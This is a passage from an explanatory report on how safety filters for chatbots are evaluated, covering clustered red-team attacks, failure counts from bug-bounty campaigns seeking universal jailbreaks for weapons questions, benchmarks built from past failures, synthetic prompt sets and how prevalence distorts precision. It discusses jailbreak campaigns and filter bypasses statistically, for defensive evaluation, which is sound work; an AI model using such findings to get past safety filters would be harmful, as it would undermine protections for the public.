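| 0.05 | 5,600 | 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 1,600 | 380 |

The figures in the last column are upper limits because they assume equal counts within each group, and the actual counts were unequal. The correlation is also an assumption. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a model that gave each worker a separate level of skill and found that some were much more effective than others, but they did not publish a within-person correlation. The correlation would also differ between filters, so a tester should estimate it from the filter's own results, using the anonymous number that the dataset includes for each worker.

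A tester could instead calculate recall for each worker and average the results, so that prolific workers no longer dominate. With ρ at 0.05, this would raise the effective sample size from 1,500 to as much as 4,100. However, it would measure recall for the average attacker rather than the average attack.

Clustering also matters when a team divides its data between training and testing. If one person's attacks are in both parts, the filter may do well simply because it has learned that person's habits. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing filters on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, all from people whose exchanges had never been used in training.

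### Failures per query

In their live tests, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted a serious failure when one method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

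| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals in the last column are based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and do not come from the paper. A count of 13 is compatible with a long-run average between 6.9 and 22.2, and a count of 1 with an average between 0.03 and 5.6. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table.

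Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the systems directly. The earlier filters and the final system had 14 failures between them, and the final system received 22 percent of the queries. If both were equally easy to break, we would expect the final system to have about three of the 14 failures. It would have one or none about 15 percent of the time, so the evidence that it is better is weak. The evidence for a difference between the earlier filters and the exchange filter is weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer failures per query for the exchange filter, but the 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19.

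Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the earlier filters. A split at least this favorable to the newer systems would happen by luck about 4 or 5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group were harder to break, but the counts are not enough to rank the three. The evidence may be weaker than this, because the Poisson calculation treats the failures as independent. If one skilled person found several of the 13, the true uncertainty is larger.

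A larger problem with counting failures per query is that the queries include all the trial and error that goes into developing a method, while a failure is a finished method. Someone who has a method can reuse it, and most of their later queries may succeed. The final system's rate of 1 in 198,000 therefore describes how much searching this group did for each method they found, not the chance that a harmful message gets through.

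The failure rate also depends on how participants searched. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, making about one query every half minute. If they had used a script to send ten trivial variants of every prompt, they would have made ten times as many queries, and the same filter's failure rate could have fallen nearly tenfold.

The campaigns also differed in other ways. For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and stopped charging queries against a credit allowance. The marking guides would tend to raise the number of failures per query, while the free queries would tend to lower it. The researchers also counted queries only from users whom the filter had refused more than 5 percent of the time, to exclude people who were using their access for something else. This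 rule is sensible, but it makes the denominator depend on the filter, since users who rarely trigger it drop out of the count.

Measuring time instead of queries doesn't solve the problem. The one failure in the final system took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries would tend to take less time than a single discovery, even if the filters were equally strong. The five discoveries against the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, longer than the one against the final system.

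An evaluation is more informative if it shows how the result changes with the attacker's effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, plots the model's success in resisting attacks for different attacker budgets. With a budget of 100 attempts, the model succeeds only if it resists all 100. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the model would survive 10 attempts 90 percent of the time but 100 attempts only 37 percent of the time. Readers can choose the budget that seems realistic for the attackers they worry about. These tests cover the model without its filters, but the same kind of plot would work for a filter.

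### Test sets made from past failures

Companies also build test sets from conversations that their systems have already handled badly, as OpenAI did for its Production Benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a model without a filter gives unsafe answers, but a team that collected its filter's past mistakes would select cases in the same way.

OpenAI created the benchmarks because its models had become nearly perfect on an older set. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the new conversations "representative of production data" and also says that OpenAI designed them to be more challenging. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them more clearly as "challenging examples" from production, chosen around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal responses. OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

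OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers in 5.2 percent of the benchmark's sexual-content conversations. When OpenAI simulated ordinary traffic, it predicted violations of the same kind in about 0.07 percent of turns. Part of this 70-fold difference is presumably because the benchmark category contains only conversations about sex, while the traffic covers all topics.

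Choosing cases that an older model failed also makes a newer model look better than it is. This is regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because luck contributed to the first result. Even if the two models are equally good, with the same chance of failing on any given conversation, the newer one will tend to fail fewer of the chosen cases, because the older one failed all of them.

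| Type of conversation | Number | Chance of failure, either model | Old model's failures, which form the test set | New model's expected failures on that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 1 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.9% on average | 590 | 251 |

The test set contains only conversations in which the old model failed. The new model fails on 43 percent of them, although both models have the same failure rate, 5.9 percent, across all the conversations. The old model would also fail on about 43 percent of the test set if it answered again, so comparing fresh answers from both models removes this bias.

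Fresh answers are not enough when the two systems have different weak spots. This is usually the case with filters, which normally give the same text the same score every time. Suppose two filters each miss 20 percent of harmful conversations, and their misses are unrelated. On a test set made of the old filter's misses, the old filter has a recall of zero and the new one has a recall of 80 percent. If both filters missed exactly the same conversations, the new one would also have a recall of zero. The new filter's result depends on how much their weak spots overlap, even though both filters have the same recall in traffic.

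One solution is to choose the cases with a third filter outside the comparison, though this favors whichever of the two compared filters is less like the third. A better one is to run both filters on the same harmful conversations and collect every one that either filter missed. Conversations that both filters caught don't affect the difference between them, so they can be left out.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which it made by having other models attack earlier GPT models. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it expects the older models to score lower for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Including these prompts is a good check on whether GPT-6 Astra merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, but it does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

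Newer models don't always score higher on the Production Benchmarks. On gore, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 80 percent of the time, and the later GPT-5.6 Luna only 58.5 percent. If selection affected this comparison, it probably favored the newer model, so the decline is more convincing than an equally large improvement would be. On extremism, three models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 had perfect scores, and GPT-5.5 scored 92.5 percent. All of OpenAI's extremism scores in that card are multiples of 1/53, so the category probably contains just 53 conversations, of which GPT-5.5 failed four.

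The perfect scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI built the set around earlier models' failures, so a later model that passes every case may have improved or may have different weak spots.

### The case for hard cases

A random sample would be almost useless for the rarest harms. If one conversation in a million asks for help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 5,000 has a 0.5 percent chance of containing at least one such request. A tester would need about 3 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding one, and about 100 million to collect 100, enough for a rough estimate of recall. OpenAI mentions the same difficulty with emotional dependency and mental distress, which it considered highly important but apparently rare in 2025.

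Some questions about a filter can be answered without a representative sample. A single successful attack, no matter who found it, proves that the filter can be beaten. When the filter is meant to block help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, this may matter more than its average performance. A company that has fixed a known failure also needs to check that the fix still works after the next update, which it can do by rerunning the inputs that caused the failure.

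*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replayed traffic generally predicts how often a model will misbehave in use better than traditional evaluations do. But when results from a hard set and live traffic differ, it isn't always clear which to believe. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the earlier card, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1 percent on difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tested the new version with real users. The hard set may have exaggerated a small change, or the trial may have included too few of the most dangerous conversations to reveal it. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

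## Synthetic prompts and public benchmark sets

A tester with no logs, volunteers or red-teamers can write the prompts or have a language model write them. Most public safety datasets contain such prompts. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. About half were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of model-generated prompts. Very few of the 144 datasets contained natural conversations with a chatbot.

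### Generation as a sampling design

Synthetic prompt sets usually start from a list of harm categories. The maker fills in templates or asks a model for prompts in each category, and software removes near-duplicates. The label often comes from the instruction, so anything the model wrote when asked for a harmful prompt counts as harmful.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a template that OpenAI used to generate texts about self-harm for training its moderation tool. The template specified the narrator, the narrator's age, when the event happened, the type of text, a word to include and the writing level. A program filled in such details at random from lists of options, which does not make the texts a random sample of what people write about self-harm. The share of teenage narrators, for example, depends on the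 options listed.

Like a sampling design, each of these choices makes some conversations more likely to appear than others. Survey researchers set these probabilities with a population in mind, but makers of synthetic prompts usually set them without traffic data. Requests that the generating model would never write cannot appear at all.

| Choice | Common practice | How traffic may differ |
|---|---|---|
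| Share of each category | Equal numbers, or whatever the model produced | A few categories may supply most of the harm |
| Share of harmful prompts | Around half | Usually a small minority |
| Wording | Full sentences that state the aim | Fragments, slang and unstated aims |
| Length and turns | One short message | Long documents, and harm that emerges over several turns |
| Harmless prompts | Near-copies of harmful ones | Mostly requests that are nowhere near the line |
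| Repetition | Near-duplicates removed | Popular prompts recur many times |

To produce training data for a filter, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) had 74 models write pairs of prompts, each with a risky prompt and a harmless one in similar wording. Training on such pairs makes a filter rely less on keywords. In a test set, however, the harmless prompts would probably make the false-positive rate much higher than in actual use, where few harmless requests look like harmful ones.

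Removing duplicates also changes what the test measures. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) removes them by comparing the words and phrases that prompts share. If WildChat were deduplicated this way, its Narotica jailbreak might count once, however many people used it. The test would then measure something closer to recall per distinct prompt than recall per message.

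Labels taken from the instruction used to generate an example can be wrong. When Markov and colleagues added many examples labelled this way to their training data, their filter got worse. In a test set, wrong labels would cause some of a filter's correct decisions to be scored as errors.

### Equal coverage of categories

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, sorted the prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories of risky request and found the categories very unevenly represented. Self-harm appeared less than a third as often as fraud. They built a set of 440 prompts, ten in each category. The set tests whether models refuse, but the same design would work for a filter.

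Balancing the categories corrects the unevenness of earlier collections, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of harmful requests found in use. Each category makes up 2.3 percent of the set, so animal-related crime counts as much as fraud. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of harmful requests in 40 of the categories and 30 percent in the other four. Its recall on the balanced set would be about 85 percent, but in a product where those four categories made up half of the harmful requests, it would be 60 percent. Ten prompts are also too few to judge a single category, since catching nine of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

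Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 prompts as commands, then made 20 altered versions of each, including questions, slang, misspellings and translations. Comparing results across the versions shows how much wording matters when the request stays the same. This is harder to measure in real user traffic, because people who write in slang may also ask for different things.

### Mixing real and synthetic prompts

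*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents an open filter, also called WildGuard, and WildGuardMix, the dataset built to train and test it. The 86,759 training items include 1,888 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, half of them harmful according to OpenAI's moderation tool. Another 9,491 items come from earlier datasets that annotators wrote. Language models generated almost all the rest, including prompts that use jailbreak tactics the researchers extracted from real conversations. The test set of 1,725 prompts with answers is entirely synthetic.

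When Rao and colleagues retrained the filter without the 1,888 real prompts, its F1 score fell from 88.9 to 88.7 on the synthetic test and by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which consists of real messages. A developer who looked only at the synthetic test would have concluded that the real prompts were useless. Some of the loss on ToxicChat may be specific to one website, the source of both ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

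Aegis 2.0 is a similar dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its potentially harmful prompts come from four sources, and only some of these fit the description in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) of prompts from real-world interactions. One source is a collection of jailbreaks found online, and another contains conversations with Anthropic's crowdworkers. Language models generated the prompts in the other two, AART and Do-Not-Answer, although people then edited those in Do-Not-Answer. A single model, Mistral-7B, wrote most of the replies, and the researchers had another model write 5,200 refusals. The test set is a stratified sample of 1,984 items from the dataset, so it represents the dataset rather than any product's traffic.

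The labels on the replies may also favor WildGuard. When people marked a conversation as unsafe, three language models voted on whether the reply itself was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues chose this jury for how well its labels matched WildGuard's, then used the jury's labels to test WildGuard and other filters. WildGuard scored 83.5 on replies, 16 points ahead of the next existing filter. On prompts, which people labeled, it led by less than 5 points. WildGuard's training on refusals could also explain its larger lead on replies, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations.

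### Whether test sets rank filters alike

Markov and colleagues also had a test set from OpenAI's production traffic, but withheld it for privacy and legal reasons. They instead released a set that combines model-generated text with text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This set has since become a standard benchmark for filters, even though much of it is web text rather than requests to a chatbot.

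Rao and colleagues report F1 scores for seven filters on this set, on ToxicChat and on their own synthetic test. One of the seven is GPT-4, a general-purpose model they prompted to act as a filter.

| Filter | ToxicChat (real messages) | WildGuardMix test (synthetic) | OpenAI's released set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 73.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 88.9 | 72.1 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 70.0 | 78.5 | 67.5 |
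| GPT-4 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 70.9 | 76.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 25.4 | 12.1 | 79.0 |

OpenAI's tool comes first on OpenAI's set and last on the other two. The rank correlation between two columns is 1 if the filters are in the same order in both and −1 if the order is reversed. It is 0.71 between ToxicChat and the synthetic test, but −0.68 between ToxicChat and OpenAI's set. Seven filters are too few for a firm conclusion. WildGuard also had an advantage on the synthetic test because its training data came from the same process. Still, the real and synthetic sets agree fairly well, and the harm policy seems to matter more than whether the prompts are real or synthetic. OpenAI's set uses the tool's own categories, which cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment but leave out most requests for help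 with crime. Markov and colleagues themselves were not surprised that the tool did best on data labelled under its own categories.

Agreement between benchmarks can also be misleading because many of them share prompts. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones.

### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0 percent correctly, but it got only 49 of the 145 new ones right (33.8 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on the new prompts is about 27 to 42 percent, so chance can't explain the drop. However, the interval assumes that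 the prompts were drawn independently from a larger population of attacks. They all came from one project, so the real uncertainty is greater.

These scores combine harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets have very different proportions of each. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A filter that flagged everything would score 62 percent on the public set and 93 percent on the new one. Young also gives each filter's accuracy on all harmful prompts together, so we can calculate recall on each set to within a few points. The ranges below reflect uncertainty about how each filter handled the 10 harmless new prompts.

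| Filter | Correct, public | Correct, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

When only harmful prompts count, Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop almost disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets, and scored higher on the public set because it correctly let the harmless ones through. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks because its score fell least. But it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, which hardly lowers its score on the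 new set.

Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to contamination, meaning that its training data included the public prompts or close copies of them. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. A tester could check by rewording the public prompts without changing their meaning. If recall fell sharply, memorization would be a likely cause.

The public prompts might also share a narrow style that a filter can learn without being trained on those exact examples. Across all the filters, the error rate was 9 to 28 percent on JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose harmful requests are mostly blunt, and 97 percent on new prompts disguised as business enquiries. But most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks, and the filters as a group misclassified more than half of those. Qwen3Guard must have caught nearly all of them, which suggests it had learned to recognise this kind of jailbreak, whether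 or not it was trained on the same ones.

The new set may itself be unrepresentative. More than half of its harmful prompts are framed as research or business enquiries, and Young concedes that the selection may favor styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. The prompts a filter is supposed to block include a question about how a company could detect and limit a disinformation campaign and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family, both of which many harm policies would allow. If 30 of Qwen3Guard's 96 errors were really correct decisions, its score would rise from 34 to 54 percent.

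All three probably contributed. The results are a good reason not to rely on a filter's score on public prompts to predict how it will handle new attacks, but they don't show that 33.8 percent is a good estimate of the filter's accuracy in a product.

### How synthetic text differs from real text

Synthetic prompts can be easier or harder than human-written ones, depending on how the maker generates them. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, had models write harmful content in the role of invented users with particular interests and strategies. This content was harder for several detection systems to catch than the content of existing benchmarks.

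In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from a detailed list of topics and from published documents. One filter passed 56 percent of their self-harm prompts as safe, compared with 14 percent of human-written ones. Its recall wasn't necessarily lower on the synthetic prompts, because some were written as if by researchers and healthcare workers, and passing those may have been correct. The human-written texts also appear to come from research on suicidal thoughts in social media posts, so they aren't a sample of chatbot traffic either.

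The same study makes a cleaner comparison between two synthetic sets of prompts on medical advice. Four chatbots answered without any warning or disclaimer about 6.5 percent of the time when a model had written the prompts from a general instruction. Changing only the generation method, to NodeSyn, raised that rate more than fourfold, to about 30 percent.

Wording may matter less when the content stays the same. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with rewrites by models, and found no significant difference in how language models handled the two sets. The study tested language models, not filters, and the rewrites kept topics that real people had chosen. The researchers also excluded 16 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation tool no longer flagged, which were probably among the most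 heavily changed.

Only Markov and colleagues made the comparison on a product's own traffic. They trained filters on three mixtures of data and scored each on that traffic. The scores below summarize precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful content |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.09 | 0.55 |
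| The same, plus 60,000 production examples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Although there were fewer production examples than synthetic ones, they helped far more. Markov and colleagues note that texts from production were usually much longer than public ones and contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Models now write far more convincing text than they did then, so the gap may have narrowed, but better writing alone doesn't make synthetic prompts representative of what a product's users ask for.

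### The case for synthetic prompts

A synthetic set contains no private conversations, so its maker can publish it and others can check the results. It can also cover harms that are too rare to find in traffic or too dangerous to collect from people. Markov and colleagues searched OpenAI's traffic for harmful examples over several rounds but still had very few in some categories, so they generated more. Rashid and colleagues say that generating examples may also spare workers from repeatedly imagining traumatic situations.

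Synthetic prompts also let a tester change one thing at a time. An early version of OpenAI's tool labelled the mere mention of Black women as hateful. To correct such mistakes, Markov and colleagues used templates that applied the same negative adjectives to groups of people and to objects. HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech filters, isolates particular kinds of mistake. Such tests can show that a filter reacts to the wrong words even if the tester doesn't know how often those words occur in use.

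Publishing a benchmark makes contamination more likely, because developers may train on its prompts, deliberately or not. Xie and colleagues propose keeping part of their benchmark private. A company could do the same with its own prompts and compare each new filter's recall on the public and private parts. The company would have to divide the prompts at random, so that the two parts differ only in who has seen them.

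## How the share of harmful messages changes a filter's score

Because harmful messages are rare in traffic, testers often use an enriched set, which deliberately contains a much larger share of them. A filter's precision is much higher on such a set than it will be in use, even if the filter treats each message the same way in both.

### Calculating precision at a different prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share π*r* of all messages, and the flag rate, as in the earlier equation, is π*r* + (1 − π)*f*. Dividing the first by the second gives

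precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula and says that few people seem to know it can predict a filter's precision at a new prevalence. The next table applies the formula to a filter with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a filter that flags nothing |
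|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.2 | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| 7.1% (the toxic share of ToxicChat) | 87.3% | 88.6 | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 15.1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

In the last row, 100,000 messages would include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. An operator who had seen only the result on the balanced set would expect about one flag in 90 to be a mistake, but 11 in 12 would be. As the share of harmful messages falls, precision falls but accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises. At 0.1 percent, a filter that flags nothing is more accurate than the real one.

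For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, this filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent, or one harmless message in 1,100. Measuring a rate that low requires many harmless messages. Suppose the 1 percent in the example came from 10 false flags among 1,000 harmless messages. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. That uncertainty hardly matters on a balanced set, where precision would be between 98 and 99.5 percent. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, precision could be anywhere from 5 to 16 percent, even if we knew the recall exactly.

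### Which scores depend on prevalence

Recall uses only the harmful messages and the false-positive rate uses only the harmless ones, so changing the proportions of the two affects neither measure. It also doesn't affect the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This holds only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, a condition that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states for the area under the curve. Discarding harmless messages at random meets the condition only approximately, because the remaining messages differ slightly from the full set by chance.

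Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the share of harmful messages. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that macro precision, the unweighted average of the precision for each class, does too, even though people often choose macro scores to treat the classes equally.

Average precision also depends on prevalence. To calculate it, a tester ranks all the messages by the filter's score, goes down the list, notes the precision at each harmful message and averages the results. The metric needs no threshold, and a perfect ranking scores 100 percent. A random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence, so it would get about 50 percent on a balanced set and 1 percent on a set with one harmful message in 100. Even the worst possible ranking scores above zero, and this minimum rises with prevalence. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect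 on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) calculates that it rises by about 30 percentage points when prevalence goes from 1 to 50 percent.

The share of harmful messages in a dataset can also change which of two filters looks better. In this invented example, filter A catches more harmful messages and filter B flags fewer harmless ones.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
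|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 90% | 5% | 92 | 26 |
| Filter B | 70% | 1% | 82 | 52 |

Rao and colleagues compared seven filters using F1, which depends on prevalence, so differences in prevalence may explain some of the disagreement between their test sets. Recalculating every score at a standard prevalence makes scores from different sets easier to compare, but the resulting precision will match what an operator sees only if the operator's traffic has the same prevalence. If testers publish recall and the false-positive rate, each operator can calculate precision for their own traffic.

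### When the messages themselves change

The formula works if the test set and the traffic contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless messages, in different proportions. Williams checked it under these conditions with artificial data. He measured a classifier's precision at each level of recall on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, and used the formula to predict the results for a set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched what he then measured.

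Real test sets seldom meet these conditions. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech filters, 68.8 percent of them hateful. They made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible. The results for Perspective, the toxicity tool that later helped select ToxicChat's messages, depended heavily on the kind of harmless message.

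| Kind of harmless message | Wrongly flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 2% |
| Neutral statements that mention a protected group | 16% |
| Positive statements about a protected group | 46% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 84% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | 96% |

Suppose 1 percent of a site's harmless messages quote hate in order to condemn it and the rest are ordinary swearing. Perspective's false-positive rate, *f*, would be 2.8 percent. If the share of condemnations rose to 10 percent, perhaps after a widely reported attack, *f* would rise to 10.2 percent. With prevalence fixed at 0.7 percent and recall at 90 percent, precision would fall from 18 to 6 percent. The operator could not detect this change from the formula, because *f* is one of its inputs.

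Recall can shift in the same way. Perspective caught every direct threat in HateCheck but only 66 percent of the hateful cases that used slurs, so its recall in practice depends on how people express hatred.

Across all of HateCheck, Perspective flagged 90 percent of the hateful cases and 52 percent of the harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.7 percent, the formula gives a precision of 1.2 percent. That would be right only for a site where every harmless message was nearly identical to a hateful one. On any other site, the formula would correct the prevalence but not the larger error, which is that 52 percent is too high a rate for ordinary harmless messages.

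### HateDay, a random sample of tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of hate-speech filters on a random sample. It shows how published scores change when researchers replace the usual test sets with randomly sampled tweets. Its figures do not carry over to chatbots, because tweets differ from chatbot conversations in length, purpose and audience.

The researchers started from a nearly complete collection of the public tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. They randomly drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in total, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful. At that rate, a group of 20,000 contains only about 140 hateful tweets, so the scores for single languages are much less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

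They then tested publicly available models on this sample, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, or its multilingual version for languages other than English. Average precision, averaged across the tests, was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random sample. The models performed especially poorly in non-European languages.

Tonneau and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap. The models confused hate speech with posts that were offensive but did not attack a protected group. The academic datasets also focused on different target groups from those attacked most often on Twitter. The researchers conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well these models detect hate in the real world, and that the models are unsuitable for moderation without substantial human review.

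### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Part of the drop would have occurred even if the models had separated hateful from harmless posts equally well on every dataset. A random ranking would score about 69 percent on the English HateCheck and 0.7 percent on the random tweets. By Boyd and colleagues' formula, a model that ranked every harmless HateCheck case above every hateful one would still score about 47 percent, more than the real models averaged on the academic datasets.

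To see how much prevalence explains, we need the share of hate in those datasets, which the HateDay study does not give. The datasets come from *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that found 75 hate-speech datasets in the same eight languages. Other studies give figures for similar datasets. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) pooled 13 datasets of tweets, and 33 percent of the posts were hateful. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports a share of 29 percent for HateXplain, an English dataset from Twitter and the social network Gab. The share is 11 percent in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018).

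The HateDay results also give a rough upper limit on the share of hateful posts in each dataset. The weakest model on the English academic data scored about 22 percent, and the weakest on the Arabic data scored about 10 percent. Unless these models ranked posts worse than chance, hate cannot make up much more than 22 percent of the English data or 10 percent of the Arabic.

A single threshold shows how strong the effect is. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

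precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (*r* / *f*)

If hate falls from 20 to 0.7 percent of posts, the ratio of hateful to harmless posts falls 35-fold, from 1:4 to 1:142. The ratio of correct to incorrect flags falls by the same factor, so a threshold that had 40 percent precision on the academic data would have 1.8 percent precision on the random tweets.

Average precision covers every threshold, so converting it to a different share of hate requires an assumption about the scores. In the next table, the scores of hateful and harmless posts are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves in each row is set to produce the published average precision at the share of hate shown. The last column keeps this distance but lowers the share of hate to 0.7 percent.

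| Comparison set | Share of hate | Published average precision | Expected at 0.7% hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic datasets, low guess | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Academic datasets, middle guess | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Academic datasets, high guess | 33% | 40% | 1% |
| HateCheck | 69% | 87.2% | 3% |

The models scored 9.4 percent on the random tweets, better than any of these predictions. On this rough calculation, prevalence could explain the whole drop, and the models were somewhat better at telling hateful from harmless posts in the random sample than in the academic data.

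That is plausible, because many academic datasets contain unusually difficult harmless posts. Dataset makers often searched for tweets with particular keywords. One Arabic dataset in the survey consists of tweets that mention religious groups, and another consists of replies to well-known female journalists during the 2019 protests in Lebanon. Harmless posts found in these ways tend to share vocabulary and subjects with the hateful ones. A random sample of Twitter has far more posts about subjects like football and breakfast, which a filter can easily recognize as harmless.

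The calculation is too crude to show how much of the gap prevalence explains. At low prevalence, average precision depends heavily on the few harmless posts with the highest scores, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable. The published figures are also averages over languages with different amounts of hate and different models. A better check would be to keep all the hateful tweets in the random sample and discard harmless ones at random until the share of hate matched an academic dataset. If the models then scored above 40 percent, prevalence would account for the whole gap.

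The error analysis shows which kinds of posts are wrongly flagged as hateful, but it doesn't by itself explain the drop in score. Confusing offensive posts with hateful ones would lower the score more than the smaller share of hateful posts already does only if offensive posts made up a larger share of the non-hateful posts on Twitter than in the academic data. In HateXplain, about 41 percent of the non-hateful posts are offensive, and a random sample of tweets is unlikely to come close to that.

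The mismatch in target groups is more likely to cause a real loss of performance, because the hateful posts themselves differ. Röttger and colleagues had already found that two of the models they tested missed more hate against some groups, such as women, than against others. If academic datasets underrepresent hate against the groups that a model handles badly, they overstate its recall, and adjusting for prevalence will not correct that.

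The models are still unsuitable as automatic moderators, because a platform that removed everything they flagged would delete mostly legitimate posts, whatever the reason for their low precision. The reason does matter for improving a filter. If the main cause is the small share of hateful posts, the filter needs a much lower false-positive rate on ordinary posts, whereas if it is a mismatch in which groups are targeted, the filter needs more examples of hate against the neglected groups.

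### The 2026 retest

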